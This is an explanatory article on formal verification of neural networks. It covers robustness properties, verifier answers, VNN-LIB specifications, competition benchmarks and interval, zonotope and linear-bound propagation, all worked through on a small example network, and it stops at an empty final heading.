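# Formal verification of neural networks, and the gap between local robustness and harm

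## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Testing checks only the inputs that engineers run, and most networks have far too many possible inputs to run them all. A verifier is the program that searches for the proof. It takes the network and a precisely written requirement, and it usually has access to the full architecture and every weight. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) assumes this access for the 39 works it surveys.

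### The network as a function

For verification, a feed-forward network is a function from one list of numbers to another. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), a current introduction to the theory, describe each layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f. Given an input vector x, the layer computes f(Ax + b). Each entry of Ax + b is a neuron, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The output of each layer is the input of the next, so the whole network is a composition of these functions.

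The activation function is what makes verification hard. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. If f did nothing at all, the layers would collapse into one linear function, and finding the lowest value of a linear function over a box of inputs takes a line of arithmetic. ReLUs put kinks in the function. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the network is still linear, but its slope can change wherever one does. Bollig gives a network with three ReLUs that computes the larger of two numbers:

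max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

Next to it is a network of the same shape with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. Even with a network this small, a reader can see every weight and still not know how the network behaves.

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, but softmax keeps their order, so a verifier can work with the raw scores. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so the label is right when the margin is positive.

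The running example is a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
score of A = h1
score of B = h2 + 0.4

Suppose that A is the correct class. The margin is then

y = h1 − h2 − 0.4

At the input (0.5, 0.5) the two sums are 1 and 0, so h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The scores are 1 for A and 0.4 for B, the margin y is 0.6, and the network gives the correct label. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same two sums as the first layer of a slightly deeper example.

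### Stating the property

A margin of 0.6 at one point does not guarantee anything about nearby points. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for a very small change to the pixels that would change the label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as small but intentionally worst-case. "Intentionally worst-case" is the important part for verification, because somebody chooses these changes to cause errors, unlike camera noise.

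To rule such inputs out, one must first specify what the network should do. A property, or specification, consists of a precondition on inputs and a postcondition on outputs. It holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One was that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is sufficiently far away. Here the precondition is a range of sensor readings, and the postcondition is a particular advisory.

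The obvious requirement for an image classifier is that it recognises dogs as dogs, but Bollig points out that nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and that anybody who could would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore mostly verify a weaker property that they can write down, called local robustness. It concerns one chosen input whose correct label is known. The precondition is that the new input lies within a distance ε of the chosen one, and the postcondition is that the margin is positive. The set of all inputs that meet the precondition is called the ε-ball.

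The shape of the ball depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice in this field, the distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image, every pixel can change by up to ε at the same time, so the "ball" is a box with equal sides. Euclidean distance gives a round ball, and a third option is to add up the sizes of the changes to all the coordinates. A claim of robustness "at 0.1" therefore means little without the norm and the scale of the inputs.

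For the running example, under the ℓ∞ norm, the property reads:

for all (x1, x2) with |x1 − 0.5| ≤ ε and |x2 − 0.5| ≤ ε, y > 0

The precondition describes a square of side 2ε centred on (0.5, 0.5). The question is which values of ε keep the margin positive throughout the square.

There is a single threshold for ε, because each square contains all the smaller ones, so a point that breaks the property for one ε also breaks it for every larger ε. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the corresponding distance, from an input to the nearest point where the label changes, the maximal safe radius. In the example, the threshold is below 0.5, because the square for ε = 0.5 contains the origin, where both neurons give 0 and the margin is −0.4. Its exact value is less obvious. The difference x1 − x2 is zero at the centre, so for any positive ε the input to the second ReLU is positive at some points of the square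 and negative at others. Such a ReLU is called an unstable neuron. Unstable neurons make verification difficult, whereas a stable neuron is linear over the whole region and needs no special treatment.

Local robustness is a property of a network around one input. To evaluate a classifier as a whole, researchers run the verifier on many test inputs and report the certified accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated ε. This gives no guarantee for images outside the ε-balls around those test inputs.

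### What the answers mean

In practice, a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the precondition and violates the postcondition (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). In the running example, the verifier checks whether the square contains a point with y ≤ 0.

SAT, for "satisfiable", means that a point violating the property exists, and the verifier returns it. At ε = 0.5 the answer would be SAT, with the origin as one possible counterexample. UNSAT means that no such point exists, so the property holds. Newcomers tend to confuse the two because "satisfiable" sounds like good news, but the query describes the violation, so UNSAT is the desired answer. The third answer, unknown, means that the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, which is not a sign that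 the network is unsafe.

A SAT answer is easier to trust than an UNSAT answer because anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it once, regardless of which program found it. An UNSAT answer covers infinitely many points, so a single run cannot confirm it. The essential requirement for a verifier is therefore soundness, which means that it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound.

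Completeness is the complementary demand. A complete verifier decides every query it supports, given enough time. It is not obvious that any program could do this for a function on infinitely many inputs, but for ReLU networks one can, and Bollig's notes contain a proof. The argument uses linear real arithmetic, a formal language in which one builds statements about real numbers from linear inequalities, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". An algorithm exists that decides the truth of any sentence in this language. It remains to translate the network, and the only awkward part is the ReLU. The statement h = ReLU(z) says the same as

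(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z)

which is already in the language. If one writes this down for every neuron, together with the weighted sums, the network becomes a formula whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Local robustness fits into the language too, as do some quite different requirements, for instance that two networks give the same label on every input in a set, or that a decision about a loan does not change when only the applicant's gender does.

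Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method that always reaches an answer can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of neurons on and off, which is four for the running example and about 10^90 for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs. Good solvers can skip nearly all of these combinations, but they aren't guaranteed to do so on a given query.

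People run complete verifiers with a time limit, and if it expires, the result is "unknown". An incomplete verifier can finish in time and still return "unknown", because it analyzes an approximation of the network that may be too coarse to decide the question. The user sees the same result in both cases, although more time may help a complete verifier and will help an incomplete one only if it can refine its approximation.

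### A million passed tests

Suppose an engineer draws a million points independently and uniformly at random from an ε-ball, and the network labels every one correctly. The engineer can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the network mislabels less than about three millionths of the ball's volume. That may be enough for a network that faces only random disturbances.

Random sampling gives much weaker evidence about the worst point in the ball. A million random draws would miss a failing region that fills one billionth of the volume about 999 times in 1,000. Regions with very small shares of the volume are common in high dimensions. A handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, has 784 pixels. The part of an ℓ∞ ball in which every pixel moves in one prescribed direction makes up 1/2^784 of the volume, about one part in 10^236. Random sampling will almost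 certainly never land there, but someone who knows the network's weights can compute a promising direction and test it directly.

Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with optimised changes on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training images, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the reported error rate was 0 per cent. When they used changes optimised against the same network, it misclassified every image, even though the changes had an average size of only 0.058 (root mean square over the pixels). A tester who relied on noise would have called the network robust. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as occupying low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling around an image.

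Testers should use the optimiser too, and a counterexample it finds is as good as any other. But if the search finds none, one may still exist. Checking the extreme points is not enough in general either. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the margin at the four corners of the square is 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the margin were a linear function of the input, these positive values would prove that it is positive across the whole square. But a ReLU network's margin can be positive at every corner and negative somewhere between them. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.1 equals 0.9 at both x = −1 and x = 1, but −0.1 at x = 0.

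Testing every possible image is also infeasible, even though a computer can store only finitely many different ones. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) consider a picture of the digit 8 in which an attacker may brighten 84 pixels that are already nearly white. If pixel values are stored as 64-bit numbers, the attacker can produce more than 10^1154 different images. Their verifier proved in a single run that a network labels all of these images as 8.

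Good test results can also fall short of a guarantee when there is no attacker. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) trained a network to predict the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from six joint angles. All 141 training positions lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, the region they considered safe. Cross-validation, a standard way of estimating the error on unseen inputs, gave an average error of 0.024 metres, which they note practitioners would regard as very satisfactory. But their verifier found admissible joint angles for which the network predicted a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre. The average error could not reveal these predictions, which were more than 0.2 metres outside the safe region. The tightest limit the verifier proved, of those they tried, was 0.575 metres.

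### Origins

Proving properties of neural networks looked unpromising for a long time. A 2003 literature survey, quoted in the blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), concluded that they did not fit the existing paradigms of software development and certification. Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 work on a robot arm was an early demonstration that automatic proof was feasible, though only for a network with a single hidden layer. The discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 made the subject urgent and gave it its standard question. Three solver-based methods followed in quick succession: Reluplex, Ehlers's method in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), and Huang and colleagues' method in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which appeared at the same 2017 conference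 as Reluplex. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In 2018 Gehr and colleagues brought in abstract interpretation, a technique long used to analyse ordinary programs, and applied it to image networks with up to 53,000 neurons.

Two families of methods grew out of this work, solving and set propagation. Solving expresses the network and the violation of the property as constraints, and a solver determines whether they can all be satisfied. Set propagation pushes the whole input region through the network layer by layer, replacing the exact set with a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every value the network can produce. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the two families constraint-based and abstraction-based verification,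 and gives "complete" and "approximate" as their other names. They were never fully separate, since Ehlers's solver already used a linear approximation of the entire network to shorten its search.

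## Choosing the property, and why the ε-ball became standard

To run a verifier, an engineer gives it two files, one with the network and one with the property. The property is usually local robustness, though the tools accept many others. Engineers choose it partly for reasons related to images and partly because it is easy to write and compute.

### Writing a property for a tool

The network file is in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a network as a graph of operations with their weights. The property file is in VNN-LIB, a language for writing constraints on a network's inputs and outputs as inequalities. Both formats are standard at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020.

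A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. In the running example with ε = 0.1, both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If X0 and X1 stand for the inputs, and Y0 and Y1 for the scores of A and B, the core of the file is:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.4))
(assert (<= X0 0.6))
(assert (>= X1 0.4))
(assert (<= X1 0.6))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The first four lines are the precondition, and the last is the negated postcondition, that A's score is at most B's.

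Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the user has to do this negation by hand. This is easy to get wrong. With ten classes, the property is that the correct class scores higher than the other nine. Its negation is that at least one other class scores as high or higher, so the file has to join nine inequalities with "or". If an engineer writes "and" instead, the verifier looks for a point where all nine other classes score at least as high as the correct one. Such points are much rarer, so UNSAT may well be the correct result for the file as written even when the network is not robust.

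The files are also long. Cordeiro and colleagues show part of a robustness query for a network with 792 inputs and 10 classes. Its mathematical definition fits on one line, but the full query takes a couple of thousand because every input needs its own lower and upper bound. On the ONNX side, nobody has formally defined what the operations compute. When Cordeiro and colleagues consulted the documentation in 2024, the explanation of convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, was a single sentence without a formula.

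*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the property language and the faults in version 1.0 that led to it. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so different solvers accepted incompatible variants. Users could not specify whether numbers were real numbers or the finite-precision numbers that computers use. The language also assumed a single network with one input and one output. Benchmark designers worked around such limits by altering the network. In one benchmark, the allowed output of an aircraft taxiing controller depends on its input, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. In another, they added the equations of a power grid, including sines and cosines, to the network as extra layers. Others merged several networks into one file, and Roy and colleagues object that the file being verified is then no longer what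 runs in deployment.

In version 2.0, a query begins by declaring its networks, with a type and a shape for every input and output. It can refer to neurons inside a network, and it can involve several networks or several copies of one. A user who writes the type "real" explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding. The following query about the running example uses two copies of the network:

```
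(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

A counterexample would be a pair of inputs in which x1 rises, x2 stays the same and the score of A falls. None exists, because the score of A is ReLU(x1 + x2), which never decreases as x1 grows. This property, called monotonicity, holds here on the whole plane, not just in a ball around a chosen input. The line "equal-to f" declares that both copies have the same weights, so the solver can reuse results about one for the other.

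Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers, asked for comments on version 2.0 in July 2025 on the field's mailing list, *vnn list*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that all 24 benchmarks in the main track came with a 2.0 version, and four of the six in the extended track existed only in 2.0. One of those four benchmarks checks monotonicity on the ACAS Xu networks.

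### Why the ball suited images

Ideally, a specification for an image classifier would cover every image the network will receive in use and no others. Researchers call this set the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of it, so the usual approach is to approximate it with small regions around the images in a dataset. The ε-ball is the simplest such region.

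The dataset also supplies the label, which the property extends to the neighbourhood, so nobody has to write down what a cat looks like. This is probably the most important advantage, and it has a price. If the label in the dataset is wrong, the property requires the wrong answer throughout the ball. Some definitions leave the label out altogether. Cordeiro and colleagues call a network f robust around an input x̂ if

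for all x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

for small constants ε and δ. If no score changes by more than δ, the margin changes by at most 2δ, so in the running example, where the margin at the centre is 0.6, any δ below 0.3 would guarantee the label. But a network that gives every image the same scores satisfies this definition for every ε and δ, and it is useless as a classifier. Certified accuracy avoids the problem, because it also requires the correct label.

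Extending the label is reasonable only if small changes preserve the true class. At ε = 8/255, a common radius for small colour photographs, each pixel value changes by at most about 3 per cent of its range, and a person would nearly always give the altered picture the same label. The verifier cannot check this assumption about people's judgements at a particular radius.

Pixel values are also close to continuous. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, which is fine enough to treat them as real numbers. A proof for a box of real numbers covers every storable image inside the box. Counterexamples need more care, because a verifier can return a pixel value between two levels, and rounding it to the nearest level may restore the correct label.

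The ℓ∞ norm is popular largely because it is convenient. An ℓ∞ ball is a list of lower and upper bounds, one pair per coordinate, which makes it the easiest region to write in VNN-LIB and the easiest starting point for set propagation. A Euclidean ball needs a quadratic inequality, and version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allows only linear ones. Nobody has shown that people perceive differences between images by their largest single-pixel change.

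Finally, a shared definition makes results comparable, but only when the dataset, norm and radius all match. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks of one architecture trained to be certifiably robust on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The network trained for ε = 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66 per cent at that radius, and the one trained for 8/255 has 35 per cent. Competition results are even harder to interpret as a measure of robustness, because designers select the images. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify, and the vision-transformer benchmark also excludes those for which an attack found a counterexample. This selection is useful for comparing verifiers, but it means that the share of queries solved does not show how robust the networks are on ordinary images.

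### Properties without a ball

Verification methods are not limited to images, although most examples in the literature use them. A verifier takes a list of numbers with constraints on them, and the numbers need not be pixels. One of the field's first showcases, the ACAS Xu system used in the Reluplex work, had no images.

ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks with six layers each. The five inputs are distances, angles and speeds that describe an encounter between two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right and "clear of conflict". The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Under one property that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A counterexample is such an encounter where the score for "clear of conflict"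 is no higher than any of the other four, so this time the file joins the inequalities with "and".

The benchmark has ten properties. Competitors check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on a single network each, for a total of 186 queries. These properties are closer than local robustness to what people usually mean by safety, because each one covers a whole class of encounters and its requirement comes from the engineers who designed the system. The engineers could write these requirements down because the networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. A single pixel in an image has no such meaning, and no range of values for it is characteristic of cats.

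The properties verified in the competition have become varied. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 scored benchmarks and describes 22 of them. The 22 are sorted below by kind of property.

| Kind of property | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded pixel changes to an image | ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, CORA, Yolo | 7 |
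| Control and collision avoidance | ACAS Xu, LSNC-ReLU, cersyve, LinearizeNN | 4 |
| Camera motion or generated images | MetaRoom, Dist Shift, cGAN | 3 |
| Synthetic tests of the verifiers | SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU, TLL Verify Bench | 3 |
| Prediction error and monotonicity | NN4Sys, Collins RUL CNN | 2 |
| Power grids | ml4acopf | 1 |
| Text | safeNLP | 1 |
| Harder versions of older benchmarks, mostly image robustness | Relusplitter | 1 |

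Some of these benchmarks could go in more than one row. LinearizeNN, for example, concerns a controller but uses an image generator to produce its inputs. Still, the familiar image property accounts for about a third of the described benchmarks, but a smaller share of the queries. In the 2026 competition, the same seven benchmarks and a new one of the same kind supplied 975 of the 3,618 queries, while safeNLP, which uses very small sentence classifiers, supplied 1,080. The competition's entrants propose and vote on the benchmarks, so these figures don't show how often researchers use each property in their papers.

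Requirements outside image classification are often easy to state in ordinary terms. The Collins RUL networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor data, and one kind of property concerns how the estimate responds when readings shift in one direction by 5 to 20 per cent. In the power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run the grid for a given demand, and its prediction must not break physical and operating limits by more than a set tolerance. The cersyve benchmark covers nine control tasks and checks properties over the entire bounded set of states that the system can be in, so nobody has to choose test inputs.

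These fields still use the ε-ball, however. One of the Collins properties is ordinary robustness, with between 2 and 16 readings changing by 5 to 40 per cent. The power-grid benchmark varies the numbers around a demand profile with a known solution, and its designers acknowledge that this variation does not exactly match physical laws.

### What the ball misses on images

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε-ball with ε = 8/255 is a box with sides of 16/255, provided that it does not stick out of the allowed range. Its share of the space of all images is

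(16/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−3694

The balls around all 10,000 test images together fill at most about 10^−3690 of the space. This fraction means little by itself, because nearly all of the space is coloured noise that no camera will ever record. Each ball still contains about 10^3780 different images that a computer could store, because each value can take 17 levels.

The realistic images that lie outside the balls matter more. If the camera moves so that the whole picture shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel takes the value of its neighbour. At a sharp edge between black and white, the value changes by the full range, about 32 times the permitted 8/255. A person might not notice the shift, but the new image is far outside the ball. The same is true of most changes in pose, lighting or background.

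The ball can also contain too much. If two images of different classes are ℓ∞ distance d apart, the image halfway between them is within d/2 of both. When ε is at least d/2, this midpoint lies in both balls. The network can give it only one label, so the network cannot be both correct and robust around the two originals. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image, so at ε = 0.5 no classifier can be correct and robust around images of two different classes. Researchers commonly use a radius of 0.3 for handwritten digits, not far below that limit.

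In such cases, a proof of robustness can guarantee an error. Suppose that in the running example the true class is B whenever x1 + x2 is below 0.9. The centre (0.5, 0.5) belongs to A, but the corner (0.4, 0.4) of the square for ε = 0.1 belongs to B. The network scores this corner 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so it wrongly predicts A. A proof of local robustness at ε = 0.1 would guarantee this error because it would show that the network predicts A everywhere in the square.

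Inputs like these, where the true class changes but the network's answer does not, are known as invariance-based adversarial examples. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that networks not only overreact to changes that don't matter but also ignore many that do. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, applied this argument to robust models. They made small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers, but the models, some of them provably robust to changes of that size, kept their original answer. They also found that training against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse on invariance-based ones. The problem grows with the radius, so it is a serious objection to large balls around digits but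 a much weaker one to a ball of radius 8/255 around a photograph.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most papers on defences studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security threat. Real attackers seldom have to start from a given image and change it imperceptibly. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can choose any picture that works.

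One reply is that small changes are also worth studying for reasons other than security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two such reasons, testing how algorithms behave in the worst case and measuring progress towards human abilities. People are not fooled by these changes, so a classifier that is fooled has learned something different from what people know. Goodfellow co-authored both papers, and they are compatible. A counterexample inside a small ball reveals a real defect, whatever the reason for looking. A proof that the ball contains no counterexample is much less useful for security, because it holds only against attackers who stay inside the ball.

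### Rotations, camera motion and generated images

One response to these limits is to verify the network on the set of images that realistic changes can produce, such as rotations. A single number, the angle, specifies a rotation of up to 5 degrees in either direction, and each pixel of the rotated image is a mixture of neighbouring pixels in the original. The rotated images form a curve in pixel space, which can extend far beyond an ε-ball while containing far fewer images than the ball does.

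To verify the curve, one can compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes over the range of angles and give the verifier the resulting box. The box contains the whole curve, so a proof for the box also holds for the rotations. But it also contains a huge number of images that are not rotations, because their pixels take values from different angles. A counterexample among these does not settle whether the property holds for rotations. Splitting the range of angles into short pieces gives tighter boxes but requires more queries. One can also add the rotation to the front of the network as an extra layer, which makes the angle the only input. The verifier then has to handle the awkward function that maps the angle to pixels. Both methods assume that the scene is flat and that a particular rule is used to mix pixels and fill the corners.

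The MetaRoom benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, replaces the flat picture with a three-dimensional scan of a room. The designers move a virtual camera forwards and backwards or turn it about a vertical axis, project the scan into images of 5,376 values, and record the range of each value. The verifier must show that the label stays the same throughout the resulting box. This region has a clear physical meaning but is tiny, with example radii of 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees. At that size, covering one centimetre of camera movement would take 500 separate boxes. The result also depends on the scan being accurate and the room staying still.

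For changes that no formula describes, researchers use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images from a short list of numbers called latent variables. The distribution-shift benchmark uses one that takes a handwritten digit and a few latent variables and redraws the digit with a slant. The benchmark connects this generator to a digit classifier and treats the two as one network. The input region is a ball of latent variables around a typical slant, and the property is that the classifier recognises every digit the generator draws from this ball. A small step in the latent variables can change many pixels by large amounts together, which an ε-ball in pixel space does not allow.

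The guarantee then depends on how good the generator is. If real slanted digits look different from the generated ones, the proof does not cover them, and if the generator sometimes draws an unrecognisable digit, the property still requires the classifier to recognise it. In the cGAN benchmark, one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network, trained together with the first, estimates the distance from the picture. The property is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance, which can hold even for pictures in which a person would judge the distance quite differently.

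In LinearizeNN, the taxiing benchmark, the controller steers an aircraft using camera images. With a generator in front of it, the combined network has only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The property is that the controller's output stays within a stated range around a simple linear formula. If the generator is good, engineers can state the aircraft's position and heading in metres and degrees, as they did for ACAS Xu, even though the controller works from images. The two latent variables have to account for everything else the camera might see, including all the weather, shadows and markings.

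## Propagating sets through the network

Set propagation pushes the whole input region through the network layer by layer. It can often prove a property without finding the worst input. If every point in the final set meets the postcondition, the verifier can return UNSAT. If some points violate it, the verifier returns "unknown", because the network may never produce those points.

Tracking the exact set soon becomes impractical. A single ReLU layer can turn a box into several flat pieces joined at their edges, and later layers fold these pieces again. Verifiers therefore enclose the exact set in a simpler shape, called a relaxation. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) defines an abstract domain as a family of shapes and an abstract transformer as a rule for passing a shape through one network operation. The method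 is sound if each transformer's output contains every result the operation can produce from the input shape. The shapes developed for ordinary programs suit networks poorly because networks have a great many nonlinear steps and usually no loops.

The methods differ mainly in how they treat unstable neurons. A ReLU neuron with input z and output h is unstable when the lower bound l on z is negative and the upper bound u is positive.

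### Intervals

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, stores two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper bound. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. The highest value uses the opposite choices. Since ReLU never decreases, its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), so the rule for an unstable neuron is

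0 ≤ h ≤ u

In the running example with ε = 0.1, both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum x1 + x2 then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference x1 − x2 between −0.2 and 0.2. This gives h1 ≥ 0.8 and h2 ≤ 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2. A few additions have proved the property for every point in the square, which checking the four corners could not do. For any ε up to 0.5, the same steps give

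1 − 2ε ≤ h1 ≤ 1 + 2ε
0 ≤ h2 ≤ 2ε
y ≥ (1 − 2ε) − 2ε − 0.4 = 0.6 − 4ε

Intervals therefore certify the label for every ε below 0.15. At ε = 0.25 the lower bound is −0.4, and the answer is unknown.

The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, which occur at different inputs. At ε = 0.25, h1 reaches its minimum of 0.5 only at the corner (0.25, 0.25), where h2 is 0. h2 reaches its maximum, also 0.5, only at (0.75, 0.25), where h1 is 1. The true margin is 0.1 at both corners. Both neurons depend on x1 and x2, but the verifier loses the relationship between their values when it replaces them with two separate intervals.

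This loss can occur without a ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with the same two sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and inputs between −1 and 1. Adding the sums gives 2x1, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each sum between −2 and 2, so it bounds the total between −4 and 4. This excess width can grow exponentially with depth, so intervals are often useless on deep networks trained in the ordinary way. They remain popular because they take little more computation than running the network twice, and because engineers can train networks on which they work well.

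### Zonotopes

To keep the link between neurons, a verifier can write each one as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, where each noise term can take any value from −1 to 1. The set of points described in this way is a zonotope. In the running example, the inputs are

x1 = 0.5 + εe1
x2 = 0.5 + εe2

and the inputs of the two ReLUs are

z1 = 1 + εe1 + εe2
z2 = εe1 − εe2

Weighted sums cause no loss here. If one adds z1 and z2, the e2 terms cancel, as they should.

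An unstable ReLU has a kink, so a single expression of this kind cannot represent it exactly. The zonotope rule encloses the kink between two parallel lines:

uz/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Because the graph bends upwards, it never rises above this line. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. A new noise term covers the gap between them. For the second neuron in the example, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so both lines have slope 1/2 and the gap is ε:

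h2 = z2/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)e3

Substituting this into the margin gives

y = 0.6 − ε/2 + (ε/2)e1 + (3ε/2)e2 − (ε/2)e3

The lowest value is 0.6 − 3ε, reached when e1 = e2 = −1 and e3 = 1. Zonotopes therefore certify the label for every ε below 0.20, compared with 0.15 for intervals.

At z = −2ε, the lower line allows h2 to be −ε, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. This doesn't weaken the lower bound on the margin here, because that bound depends only on how large h2 can be, but it can weaken the bounds in other networks.

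### Linear bounds and back-substitution

The two lines need not be parallel. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, place the best-known verifiers of the time in a single framework, in which the zonotope method and a few others use parallel lines, while DeepPoly and CROWN drop this restriction and verify more. DeepPoly and CROWN are essentially the same method, developed by two groups. Its rule for an unstable neuron is

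αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

Any line y = αx with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 stays below the ReLU. If the neuron's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the usual choice is α = 1 when u is larger than −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between this line and the upper bounding line.

The verifier then works backwards from the output, a procedure called back-substitution. For the running example it starts with

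y = h1 − h2 − 0.4

The first neuron is stable, so h1 is exactly x1 + x2. The second has a minus sign in front of it, so a lower bound on y requires an upper bound on h2. The upper line gives h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + ε, and therefore

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)/2 − ε − 0.4
y ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − ε − 0.4

The verifier inserts numbers only at this step. The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs equal 0.5 − ε, where it is 0.6 − 3ε. The terms in x1 have partly cancelled, which could not happen with intervals.

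At ε = 0.25 the bound is −0.15, so the answer is again unknown. The bound is reached at (0.25, 0.25), where the upper line allows h2 to be 0.25. The real h2 there is 0, and the overestimate of this one unstable neuron accounts for the entire error. The real margin is 0.1, so the point is not a counterexample.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution through each layer until only the inputs remain. It needs l and u to draw the lines for each unstable neuron in every hidden layer. It usually finds these bounds by a separate back-substitution from each of those neurons, starting with the first layers. Loose bounds in early layers lead to wider triangles in later layers, which loosen the bounds after them. A faster variant takes all the intermediate bounds from intervals and back-substitutes only once, from the output.

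### Optimised slopes

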